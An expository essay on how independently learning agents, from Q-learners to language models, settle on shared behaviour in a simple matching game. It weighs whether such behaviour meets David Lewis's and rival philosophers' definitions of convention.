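# Stable coordination among interacting learning AI agents

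## Coordination problems and agents that learn separately

A coordination problem has several outcomes that would each suit everyone, provided everyone chooses matching actions. In road traffic, for example, everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, but a mixture causes crashes. Software agents now face such problems too. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give the example of self-driving cars, which benefit from understanding local conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. Agents that learn from experience often end up behaving alike, even when nobody has written one set of rules for all of them. Game theory, machine learning and philosophy all bear on the question of whether this shared behaviour is a stable solution to the problem or an accident that resembles one.

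Most of the difficulty of coordination is present in a very small game. Two agents each pick F or J at the same time, without talking. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used these payoffs in experiments with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) print the full instructions for the version with F and J in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*.

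| | Partner picks F | Partner picks J |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks F | 100 | −50 |
| Agent picks J | −50 | 100 |

Each number in the table is a payoff, the value of an outcome to the agent. If the partner picks F with probability p, picking F earns the agent 100p − 50(1 − p) on average, or 150p − 50, and picking J earns 100 − 150p. The difference in favour of F is 300p − 150, which is positive exactly when p is above one half. Against a partner that picks F 60% of the time, F earns an average of 40 points a round and J earns 10. If the partner picks F 40% of the time, the two figures swap. At 50%, both choices earn 25, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

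The threshold stays at 50% for any reward and penalty, as long as they are the same for F and J. To choose well, the agent then only needs to know which letter its partner is more likely to pick. If a match on F earned 200 points, F would be the better choice whenever the partner picked it more than 37.5% of the time.

### Two equilibria and no reason to choose between them

A strategy is a rule for choosing, such as "always F" or "F with probability 0.6". *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) describes a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies from which no agent benefits by switching alone. Both agents choosing F is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to J alone would drop from 100 points to −50. Both choosing J is another, for the same reason. Both equilibria are also strict, meaning that an agent that switches alone does worse,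 in this case by 150 points.

The game has a third Nash equilibrium, in which both agents choose by tossing a fair coin. Either letter earns an average of 25 points against a coin, so neither agent gains or loses by switching, which is why this equilibrium is not strict. If one agent drifts to picking F 51% of the time, F earns the other 3 points a round more than J, and tossing a coin is no longer the other's best reply. The strict equilibria hold up under much larger deviations. When both agents play F, either one could play J by mistake in almost half of all rounds and F would still be the other's best reply.

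The agents must still choose between F and J, and the payoffs don't favor either letter, since both equilibria give both agents the maximum. Trying to avoid the worst outcome doesn't help, because the worst case is −50 for either letter. Shoham and Tennenholtz make the same point about their version of the game, which pays 1 and −1. Reasoning about the partner is circular, because F is right if the partner picks F, and the partner should pick F if it expects the agent to pick F. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, warn that agents who choose at random or from personal bias risk a mismatch. They list three solutions: let the agents communicate, impose a rule on them, or let them learn to match by playing repeatedly.

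People can also coordinate by picking whatever stands out. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there had no advantage over meeting elsewhere. Language models may be able to do something similar, which is important below.

### Two kinds of learning agent

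A reinforcement learner starts with a policy, which is the same thing as a strategy in game theory, and adjusts it according to the rewards it receives. The simplest method for a game like this one is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q of what each letter is worth. After picking a letter and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate for that letter part of the way towards the reward:

Q ← Q + λ(r − Q)

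The learning rate λ sets how far each payoff moves an estimate. With λ at 0.1 and both estimates starting at zero, a mismatch on F lowers the estimate for F to −5, and a match on J then raises the estimate for J to 10. The agent now favours J. It still tries F occasionally in case the estimate is wrong, but it experiments less over time.

Claus and Boutilier ran two such learners on a matching game with a reward of 10 for a match and 0 for a miss. The pair coordinated within a few dozen rounds, and across 100 trials they reached each of the two equilibria about half the time. Early luck determined which one they reached, because the updates amplified it.

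A language model playing the same game adapts through the text in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The prompt that Barrie and Törnberg print gives the model the payoff rule, a history of past rounds (its own letter, its partner's letter and the points) and its current score, and the model then names a letter. The model retains nothing between calls, so earlier results must go into the next prompt, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Ashery and colleagues started each agent with an empty record that grew to hold its last five interactions, after which each new interaction replaced the oldest.

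Their measurements of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show that a single round of history can strongly affect a model's choice. Choosing between the letters Q and M with no history, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. After one round in which it had played Q and its partner had played M, it picked M 95.1% of the time, with the same weights. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces the live model with a table of probabilities, with one entry for each possible state of memory. The table's behaviour closely matches that of the real model.

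Only the reinforcement learner changes its weights, which are two estimates in the toy game and the parameters of a neural network in larger systems. The distinction is slightly blurred, because *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block with examples in its prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them and with slightly altered weights. But the language model's stored weights don't change, and deleting the record removes whatever the model learned from it. A reinforcement learner that has learned to play F keeps playing F after its experiences are deleted. Its patterns of behaviour are therefore stored in its weights, while the language model's depend on both its weights and the record.

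*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats language-model agents as forecasters that use past play to estimate what their partner will do, then respond to that estimate. In the F/J game, an agent would estimate p and compare it with one half. This idealisation is useful, but a model that merely repeats whichever letter won last time would often make the same choices.

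### Independent learning and the moving target

In independent learning, each agent updates its own behaviour from its own experience, with no shared controller. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) gives a strict version in which each player keeps its policy fixed during an episode, sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and then updates its policy without communicating with the others. The language-model agents above are independent only in the broader sense, because their record includes the partner's choices.

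Seeing a partner's choices may not help much. Claus and Boutilier compared their independent learners with "joint action learners", which observe the partner's moves and keep beliefs about its strategy, and found that the joint action learners did only somewhat better. They argue that the extra information is averaged away because the agent must still reduce everything it knows to one value for each of its own actions.

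The deeper difficulty is that each learner's partner is also learning. Suppose the partner picks F 60% of the time and a Q-learner has worked out the correct values, 40 for F and 10 for J. The partner, learning from its own rewards, then drifts to picking F 40% of the time. The correct values are now 10 for F and 40 for J, so the learner's estimates are reversed even though the rules and payoffs haven't changed. At a learning rate of 0.1, it needs on average about seven more tries of each letter before the estimates swap order, and by then the partner may have changed its behavior again.

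Agents that learn separately face a moving-target problem, caused by what is technically called non-stationarity. The standard guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that an action's consequences follow fixed probabilities. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that an independent learner faces a fixed decision problem while the other agents' behavior stays fixed, but not once they learn too. The learner also can't average out the changes as background noise because, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses, they come from the structured learning of the other agents.

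Agents with fixed weights can still be moving targets for each other, because their behaviour changes with the record of past rounds. Suppose two of the Llama agents have just mismatched, one playing Q and the other M, and they meet again. (The actual experiment paired agents at random, so this is a calculation from the published probabilities.) The first switches to M with probability 0.951, and the second switches to Q with probability 0.995. Each switch is a sensible response to what the other agent did, but the chance that they match is about 5%. If they miss again, the chance of a match in the third round is about 53%, based on the published figures for a two-round record, because the model is less likely to switch after two failures.

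Independent learners can still perform satisfactorily in practice, although they may fail to converge outside several special settings, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory. Matching games are relatively easy for them. If one agent becomes slightly more likely to choose F, the other gets a higher expected reward from F and becomes more likely to choose it too, which raises the first agent's expected reward from F. Each agent's learning therefore tends to reinforce the other's. Agents also have little reason to leave a match once they have found one. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a repeated two-action game tended to stay coordinated indefinitely. Random first choices would have matched in roughly half the episodes, so the experimenters started every episode from a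 mismatch to ensure that the agents still had to coordinate.

### Self-play

Much training avoids the need to find a partner by having the agent play itself. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. Well-known systems for Go, chess and poker used this method. Researchers who study coordination use the term more loosely, for any agents that trained together.

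In the F/J game, self-play with a single policy makes the problem much easier. If the policy picks F with probability q, two copies match with probability q² + (1 − q)². The policy earns 25 points a round when q is 0.5, 28 when it is 0.6, and 73 when it is 0.9. Favoring either letter raises the score, so training strengthens whichever preference the policy already has until it always picks that letter. The copies never have to learn about each other. Two separate training runs can just as easily end on different letters, which becomes clear as soon as agents from separate runs are paired, a test called cross-play.

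*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same language model on one-shot games without communication, where each copy knew that its counterpart was the same model. In most kinds of two-player game, the copies scored above the Nash baseline. Open-weight models scored below it in games where the players had to choose differently, and in games where the players wanted to match but preferred different options. A shared prior, meaning a tendency the agents have in common before they interact, would produce much of this pattern. For example, two copies that each independently pick the same option 90% of the time match in 82% of rounds, so they do well in games that reward matching and badly in games that penalize it. Reasoning about an identical counterpart could also explain the successes, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

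### What two agents on F leave unexplained

If two agents have both picked F for a thousand rounds, have they settled on it, or would they drift away over a longer run? Two agents in a matching game are the easy case. Settling is harder with larger groups, more actions or partly opposed interests. It is also harder in the naming game, where agents from a population meet in random pairs and none of them aims at a group-wide choice.

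Agents that settle on F may do so for different reasons. One may pick F because its partner does, and would switch to J if p fell below one half. David Lewis's definition of a convention depends on agents of this kind. Another may pick F because training biased it towards that letter, and a third because it has read how such games usually end. Any two of these agents would earn the same 100 points a round together, so their scores can't be used to tell these reasons apart.

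Changing an agent's partner might reveal whether it picks F conditionally or out of habit, whereas watching the same pair for another thousand rounds won't. Against a newcomer that always picks J, an agent that picks F conditionally should lose 50 points a few times and then switch, while one that picks F out of habit will go on losing. The test is less conclusive for language models. When Barrie and Törnberg asked a range of models about the game, most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. A model could therefore switch at the right moment either because it has inferred its partner's behaviour or because it has recalled how players in such games are supposed to act.

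## What makes a shared regularity a convention

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) set out to explain how a group can have a convention that nobody agreed to. Language was his main example, since people could hardly have agreed on their first words without already having some. Lewis argued that once people have solved a coordination problem by following some pattern, each has grounds to expect the others to follow it again, and that expectation is a reason to follow it too. Every success strengthens the expectation, so the pattern can last indefinitely without a promise to follow it or a ruler to enforce it.

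In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back. The opposite rule would have worked almost as well, and so would a rule that the older person rang. A convention can therefore require different actions from different people, as long as the actions fit together.

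### Lewis's definition

Lewis began with a rough definition and revised it as the book went on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes the strict form. A regularity R in how a population acts in some recurring situation is a convention if and only if, whenever the situation arises:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
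- everyone prefers universal conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform;
- everyone would prefer universal conformity to some other regularity R′ on the same terms, where nobody can follow both R and R′ at once.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population. Lewis's final definition keeps these conditions but allows occasional exceptions, so one driver on the wrong side of the road doesn't end the convention.

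The conformity requirement excludes rules that people approve of but don't follow. It also excludes a population split 60 to 40 between F and J in the matching game, even though F would then be the better choice for each agent.

The expectation condition excludes matches by luck. If two agents pick at random and both happen to pick F, neither has relied on the other. The condition is harder to apply to a simple reinforcement learner, which stores values and has no separate model of its partner. Its estimate for F does reflect how often the partner picks F. If the partner does so with probability p, F earns 150p − 50 points on average, so an estimate of 85 corresponds to a partner that picks F 90% of the time. But a slot machine that gave 100 points on 90% of plays and took 50 on the rest would produce the same estimate. The learner has an expectation about its payoffs, which an observer can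 choose to interpret as an expectation about another agent.

Requiring similar preferences rules out regularities that arise from conflict. Lewis points out that equilibria occur even in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Two opponents can behave with perfect regularity, each playing the best reply to the other in every round. But each would still prefer that the other make a mistake, so they haven't solved a shared problem.

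The definition centres on a conditional preference. If every agent but one conforms, that agent must prefer to conform too, and the others must prefer that it does. A Nash equilibrium requires only that agents be content with their own choices, while a convention requires that they also be content with everyone else's. Lewis gives the example of partygoers who want to dress like the majority but would also enjoy having a few oddly dressed guests to sneer at. If they all wear similar clothes, the result is an equilibrium, because nobody regrets his own outfit. Lewis doesn't count it as a convention, because the guests wish that some of their enemies had dressed differently. The matching game meets the condition, since a mismatch hurts both agents.

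Agents may also have a separate reason to conform. American drivers keep right partly because the police will stop them if they don't. Lewis argues that this makes no important difference, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, despite the police. The same reasoning applies to the matching game. If agents get a 60-point bonus for picking F, whatever their partner does, then against a partner that picks J, F earns 10 and J still earns 100, so agents would still follow each other to J. With a bonus above 150 points, F becomes the better choice against any partner. The agents then no longer have a convention, although an observer would still see them pick F every time.

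The requirement that a convention have an alternative excludes regularities such as eating and sleeping. It also creates a problem in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Seumas Miller that hunting hare can't be a convention on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter gains nothing when the other hunts hare too. Stag hunting then has no conventional alternative, so it isn't a convention either, which Miller thinks is wrong. Lewis does say in his first chapter that catching rabbits separately is a convention, but there he was using his rough definition, which requires only that each hunter prefer to conform when the others do. The dispute comes from the stricter wording, which also requires agents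 to want the others to conform.

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two agents both pick F, expect each other to pick F, and would each switch if the other did, but each wrongly believes that the other is a simple program that always prints F. This case meets every other condition for a convention but lacks common knowledge, because neither agent knows that the other wants to match. If J later became the better option for both, neither would see any point in trying to switch together.

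Common knowledge is also the easiest condition to attack. The philosopher Tyler Burge describes an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge concludes that arbitrariness is a property of the situation and that the participants needn't be aware of it. This seems right, and it matters for reinforcement learners. A Q-learner with two numbers in memory can't know that its partner knows anything, but an observer can still establish that the pair would have settled just as well on J.

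Lewis changed the definition again in 1975, dropping the conditional preference and requiring only that the expectation of conformity give everyone a good reason to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he wanted conventions to cover beliefs, such as a listener's belief in what a speaker says, and people don't normally have preferences about their own beliefs. The 1969 version is more useful for agents choosing letters, because we can define a conditional preference fairly exactly in terms of their payoffs.

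### Conditional and reflexive preferences

An agent with a conditional preference prefers to follow a pattern if the others follow it. An agent with a reflexive preference, as the term is used here, prefers to follow the pattern if the others follow it and also have this same reflexive preference.

Conditional and reflexive preferences differ when an agent discovers that its partner is a script that always prints F. An agent with a conditional preference keeps picking F because its partner does. An agent with a reflexive preference no longer has its reason to pick F, even though it would still earn 100 points a round by doing so. Lewis's definition gives every agent a conditional preference and makes it common knowledge that they all have one, but it doesn't make one agent's preference depend on another's.

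In a single round with fixed payoffs, a partner's motives make no difference to an agent's score. The agent might still have good reason to care about them if payoffs can change. Two agents that both want to match can switch to J together if J's payoff rises, but a scripted partner can't switch.

The definition is circular because each agent's preference refers to the other's, but it is still coherent. If both agents have the preference, they can consistently both follow F, in which case each agent's condition is met, or both hold back, in which case neither is. Agents with reflexive preferences therefore face a further coordination problem over whether to follow F or hold back.

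The phrase "reflexive preference" has no settled use. Economists usually call a preference reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself, a technical requirement that doesn't involve other people. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses the word differently, to describe "reflexive agents" that work out for themselves what an economist would otherwise work out for them. Its mathematics is the closest available to a formal version of following a pattern because others follow it.

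### Agents whose goal is a fixed point

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent ranks outcomes and picks the action that leads to the best one. Hedges and colleagues instead describe an agent by a selection function, which takes a context and returns the actions that suit the agent. The context is itself a function that gives the outcome of each action the agent could take. The rule "pick the action with the highest payoff" is one selection function among many.

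Their main example is a contest with two candidates, A and B, and three judges who decide by majority. Suppose that the first judge has no favourite and simply wants to vote for the winner. Hedges and colleagues call her a Keynesian agent, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people trying to guess which face in a beauty contest the other entrants will choose. Let w(x) be the winner if she votes for x. She is satisfied with any vote in the set

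fix(w) = {x : w(x) = x}

Her goal is to vote for a fixed point of w, which is a value that w returns unchanged. The other judges' votes determine which votes are fixed points. The last column shows the choices of an ordinary judge who wants A to win.

| Other two votes | Winner if she votes A | Winner if she votes B | Wants to back the winner | Wants A to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | A | A | A | A or B |
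| A and B | A | B | A or B | A |
| B and B | B | B | B | A or B |

In the paper's example, the second judge prefers A and the third prefers B. If both vote that way, the first judge decides the contest. If she wants A to win, she must vote A. If she wants to back the winner, she can vote either way, because whichever candidate she picks will win. When the other two judges agree, her vote can't change the result. She can then vote either way if she cares only about the result, but she must vote with the others if she wants to back the winner.

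Now suppose that all three judges want to back the winner. If two vote for A and one votes for B, the one who voted for B should have voted for A. The judges are all satisfied exactly when they vote unanimously, whether for A or for B. The contest is now a coordination problem with two solutions, although no judge has an interest in agreeing with the others for its own sake.

Some contexts have no fixed point. If a rule elected whichever candidate the first judge voted against, no vote would be right, and Hedges and colleagues suggest treating every vote as equally acceptable. This rule also shows why a ranking of candidates can't express her goal of backing the winner. Either A or B could win both under this rule and when the other votes are split, but she can back the winner only in the second case.

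An ordinary payoff can still produce exactly the judge's choices in the table if it depends on her vote as well as on the winner. It gives her 1 for voting for the winner and 0 otherwise. Under the perverse rule she gets 0 either way, so she is again indifferent. Hedges and colleagues accept this, but they object that the modeller has to work out who wins, compare the winner with the judge's choice and then assign 1 or 0, whereas the fixed-point rule describes what the judge is trying to do. It also shows how the judge resembles two friends who want to meet at the same restaurant. Each friend's rule is to pick the place where the other ends up, which is a variant of the same formula.

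For learning agents, payoffs have an advantage over the fixed-point rule because the rule needs each action to have a definite outcome. When a partner picks F 60% of the time, the outcomes are uncertain, but F still has the higher expected payoff.

The judge's goal is conditional but not reflexive, because she would be just as satisfied if two voting machines replaced her colleagues and produced the same votes. To represent a reflexive preference, the context would have to include the other judges' goals as well as their votes.

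### Hard cases for the definition

When it rains, everyone opens an umbrella and expects others to do the same, but this regularity isn't a convention. Each person opens an umbrella to stay dry and would do so even if nobody else did. Even when almost everyone has opened one, she doesn't mind whether the last person does. The conditional preference that a convention requires is therefore missing. There is also no alternative regularity, because nobody would prefer to get soaked if everyone else did. Both conditions are also missing when separately trained agents each earn more from F whatever their partners do.

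A shared prior is a harder case, where agents from separate training runs all lean towards the same word before they meet. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, compare learned conventions with the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. Other dances would have worked as well, and different species do seem to have different ones, but an individual bee may have little choice about how it dances. Lepore and Stone conclude that Lewis's account doesn't seem to fit hardwired strategies or innate focal points, because the agents couldn't have followed another pattern.

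Many agents with a shared prior are less rigid than bees. In Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, groups of three people repeatedly chose between a red button on the left and a blue one on the right, and earned money if all three matched. About two-thirds chose red in the first round, perhaps because people tend to look first at the left of a screen. Groups were then twice as likely to settle on red as on blue. The shared preference helped select the colour, but it needn't be what kept groups on it, since some settled on blue. Language models can be just as flexible. The Llama agents described earlier usually abandoned a letter after a single mismatch. A shared prior is therefore compatible with a convention if the agents would abandon the favoured word when their partners did.

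The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to treat a convention's arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending partly on how likely the outcome was to emerge. On these proposals, a population that ended on F in 95 out of 100 runs would be less conventional than one that did so in 50.

Even with no reward for matching, agents might see which letter most others have picked and pick it too. They conform, they may expect others to conform, and they would have picked J if the majority had. But because they gain nothing by matching, they have no coordination problem to solve, and their shared choice is only an imitated regularity.

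Copying would become a coordination problem if the copiers wanted to fit in, because Lewis's payoffs measure how desirable an outcome is to an agent. Showing that they want this requires independent evidence, such as agents giving up points in order to match. If copying alone counted as evidence, every copier would automatically have the right preference and the condition would exclude none of them.

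Agents that match out of habit can still be following a convention if a reason lies behind the habit and would take over when the habit failed. Lewis says that a child who conforms to a language without any reason for doing so isn't a party to the convention. Taken strictly, this seems to exclude most adults most of the time, since hardly anyone thinks about why they keep to one side of the road. But a driver who keeps right without thinking will move over if she sees traffic coming at her in her own lane. Lewis also describes four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement but still search in different directions, because each knows that this gives him the ground to himself.

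For a learner, the question becomes how quickly it switches when its partner does. Suppose a Q-learner values F at 100 and J at zero, has a learning rate of 0.1, and faces a partner that has switched permanently to J. If it doesn't explore, it will pick F eleven times in a row, losing 50 points each time, before its estimate for F drops below zero. The same update rule produces both the eleven rounds that look like habit and the switch in the twelfth that looks like a conditional preference. Only an agent that never switched would clearly fail Lewis's condition, and some reinforcement learners do continue a pattern by habit even when their interests conflict.

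The last case, from O'Connor's (2026) *Convention for One*, involves only one person. Kate takes a pill when she wakes at night and can't remember in the morning whether she took it, so she starts tipping over the bottle afterwards as a signal to herself. The signal is arbitrary, because she could equally have kept the bottle tipped over and stood it upright after taking the pill. It solves a coordination problem between the earlier Kate, who knows whether she took the pill, and the later Kate, who has to act. Marmor (1996), in *On convention*, denied that one person can have a convention, arguing that coordination problems arise from not knowing what other agents do, and that people know their own past behaviour. O'Connor's examples answer this well, since Kate doesn't know whether she took the pill.

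Under Lewis's wording, Kate has a convention only if her earlier and later selves count as a population. Lewis briefly considered that possibility in 1975, but O'Connor thinks he regarded it as unusual and not literally a convention. She admits that nothing will persuade someone who insists that conventions are social by definition. Still, the idea fits software well. A language model that retains nothing between calls depends on notes in its prompt much as Kate depends on the bottle, and a policy trained against copies of itself settles on F without playing against a different policy. O'Connor expects one-person conventions to be less stable than those of groups, because only one person has to change her mind. The self-play policy is similar, since a single update changes both players.

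### Whether conventions carry an obligation

Lewis's agents follow a convention because it suits them. Many philosophers think this leaves out an essential part of convention, that people feel they ought to conform. Margaret Gilbert describes a community whose members all take tea at four. When Sally invites Charles for five, he is a little surprised but doesn't think she has done anything improper. Gilbert says this community has no convention about teatime. In her view, a convention exists when people have jointly committed to a principle of action, so that each is answerable to the others for following it. Her account also covers conventions that people have largely stopped observing, such as sending thank-you notes after dinner parties. Lewis's conformity condition excludes these.

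Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention exists, conforming satisfies a person's own preferences and those of the others, who reasonably expect it, and people generally think that one ought to do what satisfies such preferences, other things being equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert answers that a tendency isn't enough, because rational agents could have a Lewis convention without anyone regarding it as binding. That is true, but it counts against Lewis only if the word "convention" has to imply obligation, and people have different intuitions about examples like the tea drinkers. Marmor adds that joint acceptance doesn't distinguish conventions from many other kinds of rule. In *Social convention revisited*, Gilbert (2008) later wrote that the two accounts are compatible if Lewis's is understood as describing an important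 phenomenon and not the everyday concept.

Guala treats the question as empirical. His groups of three played nine rounds with the red and blue buttons, earning 10 tokens each whenever all three matched. Before the tenth and last round, one player privately learned that the payoffs had changed. Everyone would get 200 tokens, worth €6, if she kept to the group's colour, but she would get 300 and the others nothing if she switched. Although self-interest now favoured switching and the players would never meet again, only 29% of those given this choice switched.

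This might have been ordinary kindness, so Guala ran a comparison in which other people faced the same choice without the nine earlier rounds. Of these people, 68% took the extra money. He infers that a history of playing together creates a pressure to conform beyond self-interest and general concern for others. The difference is large and the comparison is sensible, but it doesn't show where the pressure comes from. People might feel bound by the rule, or they might have grown attached to their partners. In one version, people conformed about as often even though a computer made their partners' moves, so they had no choices by their partners to repay. This is evidence against simple reciprocity, but players could still feel loyal to partners who stood to lose money.

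Habit is another possible explanation. Guala rejects it partly because players in a related experiment played four rounds with the tempting payoffs and conformed about as much in the last round as in the first. However, four rounds is a short time to break a habit.

By Lewis's definition, the player who learned of the new payoffs no longer had a convention to follow in round ten, since she earned more by breaking the pattern while the others kept to it. Most players in that position followed it anyway. The experiment therefore counts more against Lewis's account of why people conform than against his definition. Evidence about human conventions may also not apply to software, because an agent that only maximised the tokens it earned would switch in round ten, however long it had played with the group.

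The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of norms, which Guala summarises, helps to explain what the player in round ten was responding to. Bicchieri distinguishes what agents expect others to do from what they think others expect of them. The player expected her partners to press the usual button whatever she did, which by itself was a reason to take the 300 tokens. If she also thought they believed she ought to press it, she had a reason to refuse the tokens.

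For Bicchieri, a convention needs only expectations about what others will do, and following it never goes against self-interest. A social norm also needs the belief that others think one ought to conform, and people sometimes punish those who don't. Guala illustrates how a norm can change a game in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so cooperation isn't stable. If guilt or punishment reduces the cheat's 3 to 0, each player does best by doing what the other does, and the game becomes a coordination problem.

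People can easily have one kind of expectation without the other. Gilbert's tea drinkers expect each other to have tea at four but don't think that anyone requires it of them. In the matching game, either kind would give agents a reason to choose F, so watching them play can't show which kind they have. A record of past letters and points gives an agent good evidence of what its partner will do next, but almost no evidence of what its partner thinks the agent ought to do.

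### Conventions without a coordination problem

Marmor objects that Lewis's theory covers only one type of convention. Drivers want to avoid crashes even before any rule exists, and either side of the road will do. But nobody had an interest in checkmate before there was chess, so the rules of chess can't be a solution to a problem that players already had. Marmor calls these rules conventions that constitute a practice.

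A defender of Lewis could answer that two players who want a game must still use the same rules, which is an ordinary coordination problem. This explains why players keep to common rules but not why those rules are worth having, which was Marmor's point. Marmor accepts that coordination conventions exist, so his objection only limits the scope of Lewis's theory. The matching game is well within that scope because its payoffs are fixed before anyone settles on a letter.

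Millikan's *Language conventions made simple* offers a more radical alternative that requires only two features. A natural convention is a pattern that people reproduce, and it spreads partly because of precedent rather than because it works better than the alternatives. People reproduce a pattern when the later instances would have been correspondingly different if the earlier ones had been different. Using chopsticks where others use them is a convention. People who learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water are also reproducing a pattern, but they do it because it works, so it isn't a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for Millikan, people can follow precedent because they lack imagination or simply want to conform. Her conventions don't require common knowledge, a preference for matching, or any reasoning at all.

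On Millikan's view, an imitated regularity can be a convention. Suppose that a language model picks F because F was the usual answer in its training text. If the text had favoured J, the model would have picked J, and F has no advantage over J. Both of Millikan's conditions hold, even if the model would still pick F in a game where matching earned no reward. The agents that copy a majority for no reward also qualify. Lewis's definition excludes both cases. The label matters little, and Lewis himself said that what he called convention was important "under any name". The more important difference is that Millikan's definition depends on where a pattern came from, while Lewis's depends on what would make the agents abandon it.

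Whether a pattern is robust is therefore a separate question from whether it is a convention in Millikan's sense. Two populations might both pick F by imitation, with agents in one copying their training text and agents in the other copying whatever their last partner picked. If newcomers arrive and 40% of the partners these agents meet now pick J, an agent with Lewis's conditional preference that knew this figure would stay with F, which is still the better choice. The agents that copy their training text also stay, but those that copy their last partner switch to J about 40% of the time. If the share of J rises to 60%, Lewis's agent switches to J, while the agents that copy their training text stay with F and give up 30 points a round. The agents that copy their last partner switch too easily and those that copy their training text never switch, even though both populations always picked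 F before the newcomers arrived.

Lewis's conditions ensure that an agent has no reason to abandon a pattern on its own while the payoffs stay the same, but the pattern can still break down. Guala cites experiments in which even very small differences in payoffs upset people's ability to coordinate, and Lewis's definition doesn't rule this out.

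## Whether separate learners settle on anything

Lewis's definition describes agents that already share a pattern, and leaves open whether agents that learn separately would ever reach one. Most simple learning rules lead to a match in matching games, but in other games the same rules can keep agents cycling through choices without settling, and even agents with identical interests can get stuck on an arrangement that falls well short of full coordination.

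The arithmetic is easiest in a matching game with actions A and B, where each agent gets 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. Multiplying these payoffs by 150 and subtracting 50 gives the payoffs of the F/J game, so the best choice against a given partner is the same in both games.

### Three learning rules

In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the partner's next move, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If the partner has chosen A in six of ten rounds, the agent picks A.

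Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, follows two such agents through a matching game. Each starts with a count of one for each of the other's actions, so it tosses a coin. If both pick A, their counts become two to one in favour of A, so they pick A again, and every further match widens the gap. If one picks A and the other B, each expects the other to repeat its move, so both switch and miss again. Their counts are then level, and they toss coins once more. Until they match, the agents therefore have an even chance of matching in every odd-numbered round, and their first match comes in round three on average.

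The coin tosses are essential. If one agent always breaks ties in favour of A and the other in favour of B, they fail to match in the first round, swap choices, fail again, and repeat this forever. Each agent sees its partner pick A half the time, as in the equilibrium where both toss coins, but they never match, although coin tosses would produce a match in half of all rounds. Boutilier notes that if agents break ties at random, the probability that they have coordinated approaches 1 as the rounds continue, and once they match they stay matched.

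That guarantee assumes that agents can see what their partners chose. Boutilier also considers robots that try to move left or right but end up on the wrong side 10% of the time, while their partners see only where they end up. A run of these errors can make a coordinated pair stop coordinating. He proposes that agents rule out the alternatives once the evidence is strong enough, and then stop learning.

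Reinforcement learning needs no record of the partner. The version that game theorists usually study makes the probability of an action proportional to the total reward it has earned. It works like an urn that starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The agent draws a ball, plays that action and puts the ball back, adding another of the same kind if the action earned a reward. After a first match on A, the urn holds two A balls and one B ball, so the agent picks A with probability 2/3. A Q-learner tracks an action's average reward per try, whereas the urn tracks its total reward, which also depends on how often the action was tried. Learning slows as the urn fills, because one new ball can change the proportions by several percentage points in an urn of ten but by less than a tenth of a point in an urn of a thousand.

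Shoham and Tennenholtz use a related but less random rule called highest cumulative reward, in which agents switch to whichever strategy has earned them the most in total. They prove that in a certain class of games, all agents in a population following this rule eventually use the same strategy. They define a convention only as this shared behavior, so their result does not address Lewis's conditions about expectations.

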